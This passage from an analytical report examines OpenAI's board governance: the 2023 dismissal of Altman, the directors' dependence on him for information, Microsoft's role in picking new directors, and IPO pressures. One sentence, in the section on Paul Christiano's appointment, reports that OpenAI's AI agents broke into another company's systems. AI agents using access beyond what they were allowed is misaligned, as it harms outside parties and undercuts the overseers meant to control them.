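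They also escaped the promise that the mission would always come before profit. Critics explained in a May 2025 letter, published by Not For Private Gain, that OpenAI had made this promise a contractual duty in the operating agreement, so it would disappear with the old company unless someone wrote it into the new company's governing documents. The new company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of others it affects. The California Attorney General (2025) and Delaware's attorney general set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change.

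### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has repeatedly put off the date. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had not decided when to list. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. In September Altman ruled out 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, links the delay to the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Friar had mentioned 2027 before Coxon resigned, so safety concerns are probably not the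 only reason for the delay.

Demand for OpenAI's shares has also been weaker than the company hoped. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the new funding in early November. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) added, without naming a source, that OpenAI was still trying to complete the round. OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when too few investors were interested.

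A listing would make it harder for one investor to negotiate a condition about OpenAI's structure, as SoftBank did. A listed company can sell shares to thousands of buyers, none of whom can negotiate such a condition. SoftBank would also lose its right to get its money back before ordinary shareholders in a sale, because under the 2025 terms its preferred shares convert to common stock when OpenAI lists.

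If OpenAI were listed on a stock exchange, its shareholders, including employees who were free to trade, could sell on any working day. If the charity then ordered OpenAI to hold back a major model, the share price could fall within minutes, and the employees whom the board needed to carry out the order could see at once how much money it had cost them. When the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, OpenAI was still private, and the decision endangered one planned share sale.

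A stock market listing would also let many more shareholders sue, or threaten to sue, the directors. Under Delaware law, shareholders must normally own at least 2% of a PBC's shares to sue its directors for failing to balance its interests, which at OpenAI's current valuation means about $25 billion worth. Once a company lists, $2 million worth is enough. These suits would be hard to win because the law gives directors a lot of room to decide how to balance profit and purpose.

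The charity might find it hardest to restrain the company in the months before a listing. OpenAI would have to disclose any order that seriously affected its business, and prospective investors could then offer less for its shares or stay away.

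## The board's dependence on the chief executive for information and relationships

OpenAI's directors faced outside pressure from staff, Microsoft and investors, but they also depended on Altman, the chief executive they were supposed to supervise. He and his executives gave them most of their information about the company. After dismissing him, the directors found that much of the company's business was conducted through his personal relationships.

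Outside directors usually have other jobs and rely mainly on the information executives choose to show them. Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 believing that it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that this structure also required the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

### Why a stricter board may know less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that wants to know more has to investigate more. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the Journal of Finance in 2007) adds a chief executive who decides what to tell the board. The board both advises the chief executive and monitors, which in the model means overruling the chief executive's choice of project and imposing its own. Information helps the board do both, so a chief executive who shares it gets better advice but also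 makes the board more likely to intervene.

The chief executive knows which set of projects is worth investigating. The directors have time to look into only one set, so they learn nothing useful unless the chief executive points them to the right one or they happen to find it. Within that set, the best project is modeled as a point between 0 and 1, and the loss from choosing another project is the square of its distance from that point.

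Let V be the expected loss from this uncertainty when the board has no useful advice to give, and v the smaller loss that remains after an informed board has given its advice. Some loss remains because the two sides want slightly different projects, so the board shades what it says. Let b be the value the chief executive places on staying in control. The board's independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and a more independent board finds it less costly to intervene. The chief executive shares information only if

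(V − v) + Iv(v − b) ≥ 0.

The first term, V − v, is the gain from better advice. Iv is the extra chance that the board will take over the decision because it knows more. When that happens, the chief executive gains v from a better-informed choice but loses b. If b is larger than v, the chief executive stops sharing information once the board's independence exceeds

I′ = (V − v) / [v(b − v)].

If the chief executive's favourite project is always 1/12 away from the best one for the owners, the model gives V = 1/12 and v = 1/36. With b = 4, the threshold is about 0.5. The chief executive tells a half-independent board (I = 0.5) everything, and it takes over 1.7% of decisions. A fully independent board (I = 1) gets no information from the chief executive. Unless it finds the right projects itself, the owners' expected loss is more than two and a half times as large, and the board takes over only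 0.7% of decisions, even though its penalty for intervening is half as large. The percentages are low because of how the model scales that penalty, so only the comparison between the boards matters.

The problem arises only if the chief executive cares a great deal about control. In this example, if b is below about 2, the chief executive would tell even a fully independent board everything.

Directors could threaten to punish a chief executive who keeps things from them, but Adams and Ferreira point out that part-time directors may not know what information they need. They conclude that making a board more independent will not improve governance unless it also gets better access to information. They also consider having one board advise and another monitor, as in some European countries. Under that arrangement, the chief executive talks freely to the advisers but, if control matters enough,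 tells the monitors nothing.

A charity's oversight board probably resembles the monitors more than the advisers. If its directors have little to offer on products or fundraising, V − v is close to zero and so is the threshold. A chief executive who values control would then tell even a friendly board very little. Adams and Ferreira admit that their model's implications for how much managers disclose would be hard to test. OpenAI is only one case, but many of the people involved have testified about it under oath.

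### What Altman told the directors

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Toner and McCauley had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to the depositions that GeekWire read. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was not surprised, because she was used to directors being poorly informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes Toner's conclusion that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

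Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her ties to Musk are a reason for caution, but her account matches those of Toner and McCauley.

Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" using existing technology, and that the board "had been talking for months" about building a chat product. He acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about this release. His defence is reasonable up to a point, since few people could have predicted that ChatGPT would reach 100 million users within two months. But management alone judged whether the launch was important enough to mention, and the outside directors could not question that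 judgement because they didn't know about the launch.

Adams and Ferreira's model does not explain this episode very well. At least one of the departures that Sutskever had waited for, Will Hurd's, came in 2023, so Altman still had a fairly friendly board when ChatGPT came out and had little to fear from telling it. Perhaps the directors' advice was of little use to him, or he didn't think of them. He did want Nadella's advice. In January 2023, when OpenAI was preparing to charge for ChatGPT, Altman texted him to ask, "any preference on when we do it?"

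The model also covers only silence, but some people complained that Altman had said things that weren't true. Murati testified about one alleged example in a video deposition. Before OpenAI released a new AI model, which the New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told her that the legal department had said the company's safety board did not need to review it. She checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the department, and found that his account differed from Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She also described the difference more mildly, as a "misalignment" between the two men.

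Altman made that statement to an executive, so the directors could learn of it only if someone at the company told them. David Schizer, Musk's expert on charities, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

The outside directors heard of another safety problem by chance. According to The Wall Street Journal's March 2025 article on the firing, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. An employee mentioned the test to one of the directors in a hallway after a long board meeting at which Altman had not brought it up.

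The directors also complained about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Field and Lopatto (2026) summarised trial testimony that the board removed Altman primarily because he had not been entirely candid about his interests in the fund. Other testimony gives less weight to any one issue. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes former directors as blaming a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

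Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. He said he was its general partner only temporarily, and had taken the role because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and giving it to anyone else would have caused difficulties (Lopatto, 2026). His testimony addresses the suspicion that he profited from the fund, but the directors' complaint was about what he had told them.

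The directors did know about some of Altman's interests. Zilis objected to a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

Altman denied lying about any of this. He blamed his dismissal on "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived people.

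The directors could not do their job properly whether Altman was deceiving them or just neglecting them. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the board corrects bad decisions one at a time, but directors can do this only if they hear about a decision before it takes effect. Dismissing the chief executive was one of the few powers OpenAI's board could use without knowing much about the company's daily business.

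### Sutskever's memo

To build a case against Altman, the outside directors needed information from someone else inside the company. They got it from Sutskever, who had already told them about his concerns. One director, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever if he had screenshots.

Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's 52-page memo came from Murati, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. They included Murati's review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board.

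He sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he was worried that it would leak. He also kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever did not check the memo's claims with most of the people it named. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman had once run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. She also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman about that. He did not ask Kwon about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo either, and two years later he still did not know whether it had taken place. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he testified. "But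 back then, I thought I knew it."

When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to these people, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed Murati. He now thinks secondhand knowledge can be useful but should be "an invitation for further investigation". He did not retract the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, and said he had learned no facts since that changed his view. Some of the memo came from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

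The memo suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever does not know whether they did, and he never discussed it with them. According to Field and Lopatto, Toner testified that the board did not pull Altman's or Brockman's personnel files or let either man give his side of the story.

The directors had good reasons for secrecy. They had only the four votes they needed, so Altman could have prevented the dismissal by winning over any one of them. Sutskever did change sides three days after the dismissal. Secrecy also protected the people who had supplied the evidence. One part of the memo alleged "Subtle Retaliation" against Murati for feedback she had given Altman.

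But secrecy made the evidence hard to check, because almost everyone who could confirm or correct it worked for Altman. Besides Brockman, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about six people he or the board might have consulted: Lightcap, Kwon, McGrew, Ryder, Peter Welinder and Diane Yoon. If each of the six had a 10% chance of letting Altman know, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The directors could have lowered the risk by asking only one or two people and waiting until the last evening, when they were about to tell Murati anyway. Kwon by himself could have told them whether Altman had misrepresented his advice.

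Hearing Altman's explanations might not have changed the directors' minds, but it would have shown them which complaints he could answer. He gave his reply about the Startup Fund to a jury two and a half years later. The secrecy also left the directors with little evidence they could readily show the staff when people began demanding it.

The directors had relied on Murati for information, which made them less dependent on Altman. At trial, she stood by her criticisms of him but described them as "completely management related", and a manager can have serious complaints about her boss without wanting the board to fire him. The directors were nevertheless counting on her to run the company in his place.

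### Running OpenAI without Altman

Altman had been central to OpenAI's fundraising for years. After Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from other donors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That was far too little for the computing OpenAI wanted, and Altman then built the relationship with Microsoft that brought in $13 billion.

The outside directors had no comparable relationship with Microsoft. Toner testified that they took no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer before they dismissed Altman. Nadella reassured customers during the crisis. He testified that the drama had been "drowning out what the customers care about" until he gave an interview to the journalist Kara Swisher.

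Murati seemed well placed to take over because she had previously been OpenAI's vice-president of applied AI and partnerships and knew both the staff and Microsoft's executives. But according to Toner's testimony, she told the board that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that, by telling her team how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. Instead, Toner said, Murati was "remarkably passive" and waited to see how events would turn out, not realising that her own position would shape the outcome.

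Murati gave a different account of the weekend, testifying that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Toner had reason to blame someone else for the board's defeat, and Murati had reason to play down her part in a dismissal that most of her colleagues opposed, but both may be right. Murati could have won the board some support by speaking up, but it had given her less than a day's notice and was asking her to risk her standing with the staff for a decision she hadn't made.

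Murati's messages show that by Sunday, two days after Altman's dismissal, the interim chief executive had stopped working for the board's side. Field reports that she refused to sign the statement in which the directors stood by their decision. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her, that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Altman was learning the directors' plans from Murati after they had kept him uninformed for weeks before the dismissal.

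Altman and Brockman could also speak to the staff directly. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." On Monday morning Murati asked Microsoft's Nadella to publicly support the team so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk.

Emmett Shear was willing to take the job, but he came from outside the company. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Shear had no track record with OpenAI's researchers that would make them trust his promises, and no time to build one, because on his first full day most of them signed the letter threatening to leave. He also had little to offer the staff, who wanted Altman back and the directors gone, because he could deliver neither without the board's agreement.

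Along with the possible merger, the directors discussed giving the job to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Amodei had worked at OpenAI and already ran a leading AI lab, so he would have needed less time than Shear to learn the business. But he might have divided OpenAI's executives further. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei, while at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired.

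Judging by Nadella's testimony, the charity had no full-time staff to help the directors. If the directors wanted someone inside OpenAI to look up a safety review, call a worried customer or talk to a researcher who was about to leave, they had to ask people who had reported to Altman until that Friday.

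## How chief executives influence who sits on the board

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for information, and he also had some influence over who sat on the board. Chief executives rarely have a legal right to choose the people who supervise them, but many have a say in practice. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explain this as the result of open or tacit bargaining between the existing directors and the chief executive over who fills vacancies. In their account, a chief executive who seems hard to replace gets friendlier directors.

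### Bargaining over independence

In the model, the directors first revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability based on the company's performance. They can then hire a replacement, or keep the incumbent and negotiate over salary and board membership. Next, they decide whether to make the effort to learn more about whoever holds the job, and they can still dismiss that person if they dislike what they find. Later profits depend on the ability of whoever ends up running the company.

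*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) sets out assumptions under which a successful chief executive can bargain for a less independent board. A more independent board is more likely to investigate the chief executive. The chief executive is assumed to want a less independent board because an investigation can only increase the risk of losing the job, and no contract can replace the enjoyment of being in charge. The directors want to stay as independent as they are. A replacement has no bargaining power because many candidates compete for the post, but an incumbent who has done unusually well is a "rare commodity" and can ask for a less independent board in return for staying.

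Directors give up independence more readily than money. They think their board is already about as independent as it should be, so a small change in independence does them little harm, whereas every extra dollar of the chief executive's salary costs them a full dollar. Suppose directors lose x² from a change of size x in independence and x from a pay rise of size x. If x is 0.1, they lose 0.01 from the change in independence and 0.1 from the pay rise.

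The model has only one round of bargaining, but repeating it shows how far a board could drift. If each new board considers its own level of independence ideal, each further concession of the same size seems no worse than the last. Ten concessions of 0.1 would add up to a loss of 0.1, as judged by the boards that made them. The original directors would have put the loss from the whole change at 1.

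A successful launch will probably raise the directors' opinion of the chief executive, who is then likely to use that goodwill to get friendlier directors appointed. The new board will probably investigate less and be slower to dismiss the chief executive if later results are poor.

Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, report strong evidence for the prediction that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays. However, Adams and colleagues cite one later study that supports this prediction and another that found no significant relationship. Hermalin and Weisbach also describe a study by Shivdasani and Yermack, which found that companies whose chief executive helped select directors later had fewer independent ones.

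Nearly all of this research covers for-profit companies. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that a charity's board also has to decide what counts as success, so its directors may disagree about whether the chief executive has performed well.

A friendlier board can sometimes be better for a company. Adams and colleagues discuss a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a chief executive can work harder to improve the company's prospects. A strong board can later threaten dismissal and take back the rewards, so the chief executive doesn't make the effort. A weak board can't make that threat as easily, so the effort becomes worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument for giving managers some security in an ordinary company, but it is less persuasive for an oversight board, whose main purpose is to intervene when the company's success conflicts with the mission.

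### Empty seats and the dispute over Helen Toner

ChatGPT's launch was one of the most successful of any product, so the model predicts that Altman would have a friendlier board by the end of 2023. But for most of that year the board became less friendly as several directors left, which gave Sutskever the kind of majority he had been waiting for. The six remaining directors disagreed about who should fill the empty seats and had appointed nobody by November.

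The prediction failed partly because the directors' departures were not part of a bargain with Altman. It also failed because the launch made Altman look extremely valuable to investors and staff, while Toner and McCauley saw it as evidence that he did not keep the board informed.

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI, and Altman tried to get her off the board. The New York Times reported the following month that he had told colleagues the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Directors usually keep their criticism inside the boardroom. Sutskever also remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a competitor. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he calls it "a strange thing for her to do" and says he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed her possible departure with Altman.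 Asked whether he had supported it, he said, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

Toner defended the paper as academic research. Publishing on AI policy was her job at Georgetown, and her duty as a director was to the charity's mission, which does not require good publicity for the business. She said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. Altman denies trying to deceive the board.

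Sutskever voted with Toner to dismiss Altman only weeks after her paper came out. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so loyalty to Altman can't fully explain his objection to the paper. His testimony makes it harder to treat the whole dispute as retaliation by Altman, but it doesn't settle whether Altman was honest with the other directors about it, and Sutskever could not remember the details of their conversation.

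Toner's seat mattered so much because the board had three employees and three outsiders, and neither group had the four votes needed to add or remove a director. If she had left and her seat had stayed empty, the employees would have had three of the five votes. They could then have filled every vacancy themselves, if they agreed with one another.

If Helen Toner had left OpenAI's board, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have removed Altman, because they would have been a majority of the five remaining directors. But if a director friendly to Altman had replaced her, his opponents would again have needed four votes and had only three.

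Adams and colleagues describe another model, by Warther, that fits this dispute better. Each director privately forms a view of the chief executive, and anyone who speaks up risks losing their seat if the majority disagrees. Directors with doubts may therefore keep quiet even when most of their colleagues share them. Sutskever seems to have faced this problem, since he waited until he expected a majority to agree with him.

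### The text messages of 21 November 2023

In the model, a board can choose from a pool of replacement chief executives. OpenAI's directors tried two people in three days and found neither could hold the company together, which made Altman look very hard to replace. He then had a large say in choosing the directors who would supervise him.

Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday 19 November the directors had agreed in principle to step down but had refused to do so officially while they vetted possible successors. Two days later, Altman discussed candidates in a group text with Nadella and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. Brad Smith, the company's president, joined later. The court first released the messages with most of the names blacked out. GeekWire reported that during Nadella's testimony in May 2026, lawyers introduced a version that showed many of the names.

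| Candidate | Background | Who suggested them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google's cloud business | Probably Altman | "Strong strong no" from Scott |
| Bing Gordon | Amazon director for 14 years | Scott | Nadella pointed out the Amazon ties |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Later joined the board |
| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella | None reported |
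| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive | Smith | None reported |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former Netflix marketing chief | Smith | "Very reasonable", according to Scott |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Not reported | "Great", according to Scott |

Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Scott suggested six more people, including former LinkedIn head Jeff Weiner and Emilie Choi, president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He also offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he said he was "not really serious".

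That morning Altman had expected a board of five, with Summers confirmed and other seats still open. Later he proposed a board of three, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and said he would return as chief executive without a seat. Under this plan, Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing. Smith objected that Summers was "smart" but "so mercurial", and too risky because he would be deciding Altman's future. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

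The messages show the final three names but not who first suggested each one. Taylor had support from investors, who had been considering him since the weekend, and from employees, whose letter had named him. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed. Altman's irritation suggests that the old directors had insisted on some part of the arrangement, perhaps on appointing Summers or keeping Altman off the board.

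In an earlier article on the messages, GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". The phrase fairly describes what happened to Greene and Gordon, but Summers joined despite Smith's objection. Of the people the Microsoft executives suggested, only Desmond-Hellmann is known to have joined the board. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, therefore exaggerated when he told reporters that Microsoft was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit".

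Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Luciano-Adams reports that Taylor told the court the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Legally, both statements are correct.

The directors needed an agreement that Altman would accept, and he was asking Microsoft what it would accept. They could ignore Nadella's opinion of Diane Greene only if Altman was willing to ignore it too. The directors had also heard Microsoft's views more directly. On Sunday, Altman had told Murati that in talks with D'Angelo, he and Nadella had both rejected a proposed board line-up.

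Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That is a sensible aim for a company that depends on OpenAI's products, but the charity's directors had a mission to protect, and the people helping to choose their successors were thinking mainly about stability.

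### Appointments from 2024 to 2026

According to a report cited by Fortune on 22 November 2023, the three-member board was supposed to appoint a larger one, and both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on it. Nadella has since said that Microsoft did not want a seat. A week after the Fortune article, Taylor (2023) announced that he would "step away" once the transition was complete. In September 2026 he still chaired the boards of both the charity and the company.

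OpenAI's directors elect new directors, so formally the board made each later appointment. Little is known about who first suggested the new members or whether Altman supported or opposed them.

Altman's return to the board in March 2024 is the clearest case. It followed an investigation that Taylor and Summers oversaw. Altman had proposed both men to Microsoft as directors, along with D'Angelo. The three were not a group of his friends, since he had accepted Summers reluctantly and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him. But once Altman rejoined, he could vote on every later appointment unless he chose not to take part.

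By May 2026 the board also included Desmond-Hellmann, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Summers had resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein.

In July 2026 David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, joined the boards of both OpenAI's charity and its company. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival with OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing. Both have experience useful for a listing. Vince worked at Goldman Sachs for 26 years and was at various times its chief risk officer and finance chief, according to the Taiwanese report *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026). Vélez is a former partner at Sequoia Capital,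 which later invested in OpenAI.

Their present jobs create a more important tie. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for the charity's control over OpenAI, points out that Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers, prominent enough that OpenAI profiles them on its website. If the charity considered delaying a model that Nubank or BNY planned to use, Vélez or Vince would be voting on something that affected his own company. A customer doesn't necessarily side with its supplier's management, however, and may even want a more careful supplier.

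Some of the longer-serving directors have business ties too. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company in October 2026, lists a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. D'Angelo showed that he can oppose Altman when he helped remove him in 2023, but he now has a personal interest in at least one deal OpenAI has made under Altman.

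The OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment to its board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. He would observe meetings of the company's board but have no vote there. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's centre for AI standards. In that government role, he was to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

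Christiano was openly critical of OpenAI when he joined the board. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes him as writing that the industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level", referring to an irreversible loss of control over AI. He thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

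It is not public who proposed him, but the board had less freedom than usual over this seat. The attorney general agreements required a second director who served only on the charity's board, and the deadline was about six weeks away. The announcement came the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when OpenAI was already being criticized because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move. This may be partly right, but the agreements did not require a critic, so OpenAI could have met the deadline with someone much less outspoken. The appointment fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, which predicts more independent directors after bad results weaken management's bargaining position.

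### Telling influence from capture

A chief executive can influence who becomes a director without capturing the board. A board is captured if its members fail to oppose the chief executive when their duty requires it. Altman clearly had influence over appointments in November 2023, but that doesn't show that the directors who joined then or later are captured.

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tried to measure capture in large and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. They defined co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. The average was 0.47. In companies with more co-opted boards, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. A rise of one standard deviation in co-option weakened the link between poor results and job loss by about two-thirds. Chief executives at these companies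 also earned more, though their pay did not depend more on performance, and the companies spent more on buildings and equipment.

Directors who met the usual definitions of independence made little difference if they had joined after the chief executive. Directors already on the board when the chief executive arrived seemed to do most of the supervising. This matters for OpenAI because the company and its critics both pay a lot of attention to whether directors are formally independent.

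Success might explain some of this pattern, since a very good chief executive can win both higher pay and a friendlier board. Coles and colleagues therefore looked at rules from 2002 that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Some companies had to appoint new directors for reasons unrelated to the chief executive's success, and all of these directors counted as co-opted. The results were broadly the same. However, their measure of forced departures is crude because it includes any chief executive who left before age 60.

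In November 2023, one of OpenAI's six directors, Toner, had joined the board since Altman became chief executive in 2019, for a score of 0.17. In late 2026, nine of the eleven directors had joined since then, for a score of 0.82. The other two were Altman himself and D'Angelo, who was on the board before Altman became chief executive.

This is a warning sign, but the measure is weak evidence about any one person. By its definition, Toner was the only co-opted member of the 2023 board, and she voted to dismiss Altman. Christiano counts as co-opted too.

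Nomination records would be better evidence because they would show who suggested each candidate, whether Altman objected to any of them, and whether the board ever appointed someone he had opposed. If the board voted only on candidates he had already approved, that would suggest capture, even if all of them had excellent qualifications. OpenAI has not published such records, and the 2023 text messages are public only because of a lawsuit.

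The directors' decisions would be even more informative, especially when safety and revenue conflict. Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that requests for more information had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. This is evidence against complete capture, but it would be stronger if the public knew how long the delays lasted and what they cost, because managers might not resist a delay of a few days that cost little.

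It would also help to know what happens to directors who disagree with Altman. Three of the four who voted to dismiss him lost their seats within a week, and directors who have joined since know that. If Christiano opposes a major release and stays on the board, other directors will have some reason to think they can object without losing their seats.

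## How explaining a decision affects whether it holds

OpenAI's employees and partners had the power to defeat the board's decision, but their choice to use it depended partly on whether they thought the directors had acted properly. The directors told them very little that would help them judge.

### Legal validity and legitimacy

In his 1995 article *Managing Legitimacy*, the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some community. A decision is legally valid, by contrast, if the right people made it in the right way, whatever anyone else thinks of it. A board has legitimacy only with particular audiences, and it can lose legitimacy with one while keeping it with another. Suchman treats legitimacy as a resource because people are more willing to give their labour,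 money and cooperation to an organisation they consider proper.

In his account, people may accept an organisation's conduct because it benefits them, because they think it is right, or because they have never thought to question it. Altman's dismissal put the employees' share sale at risk, so few of them would accept it out of self-interest. The directors couldn't rely on habit either, since most employees had probably never seen the board overrule the chief executive. They had to persuade people that the dismissal was right, either because of what Altman had done or because the board had treated him fairly.

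### What the board said that weekend

In its announcement on Friday 17 November, the board said Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". OpenAI published this serious charge without an example, so readers could not tell whether he had forgotten to mention something or committed fraud. The directors wrote more about Murati's qualifications than about Altman's failings, and they referred to "a deliberative review process" without describing it. Lopatto reported from the courtroom that, according to Altman's testimony, he called this "a terrible way to execute it" when the directors told him of their decision, and they answered that it was too late to stop.

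On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo. Oreskovic quotes him as ruling out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Lightcap blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". His memo may have reassured people who feared a scandal, but he had also ruled out most of the reasons that might have led employees to accept such a sudden dismissal.

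*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Murati and other OpenAI executives told the directors to explain Altman's firing or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. The directors were reluctant to give their reasons. The executives did not carry out the threat immediately, as Murati and Lightcap were still at OpenAI on Monday, when they signed the staff letter.

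In its Sunday statement, the board wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency" had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". It was repeating Friday's reason in stronger words, still without an example. The directors had also spent the weekend discussing his return. In texts that Field describes, Altman asked Murati why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". They may have been negotiating only because OpenAI was falling apart, but the talks about reinstating Altman gave people less reason to believe that the board couldn't trust him.

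Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about the specifics of their decision. Courthouse News reports that he suspected "jealousies" and called the episode "amateur city". Nadella had helped Altman, so he had a motive to make the board look incompetent, but employees had made the same complaint at the time. Murati had heard the board's reasons and still tried to reverse its decision.

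### Toner's remark about the mission

Toner replied to the executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which was probably the most damaging thing a director said that weekend. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says he thinks she put it "even more directly than that".

Toner described a similar argument in an interview the following month. An OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately. She held that the charity's mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "comes first" (Fortune, 2023).

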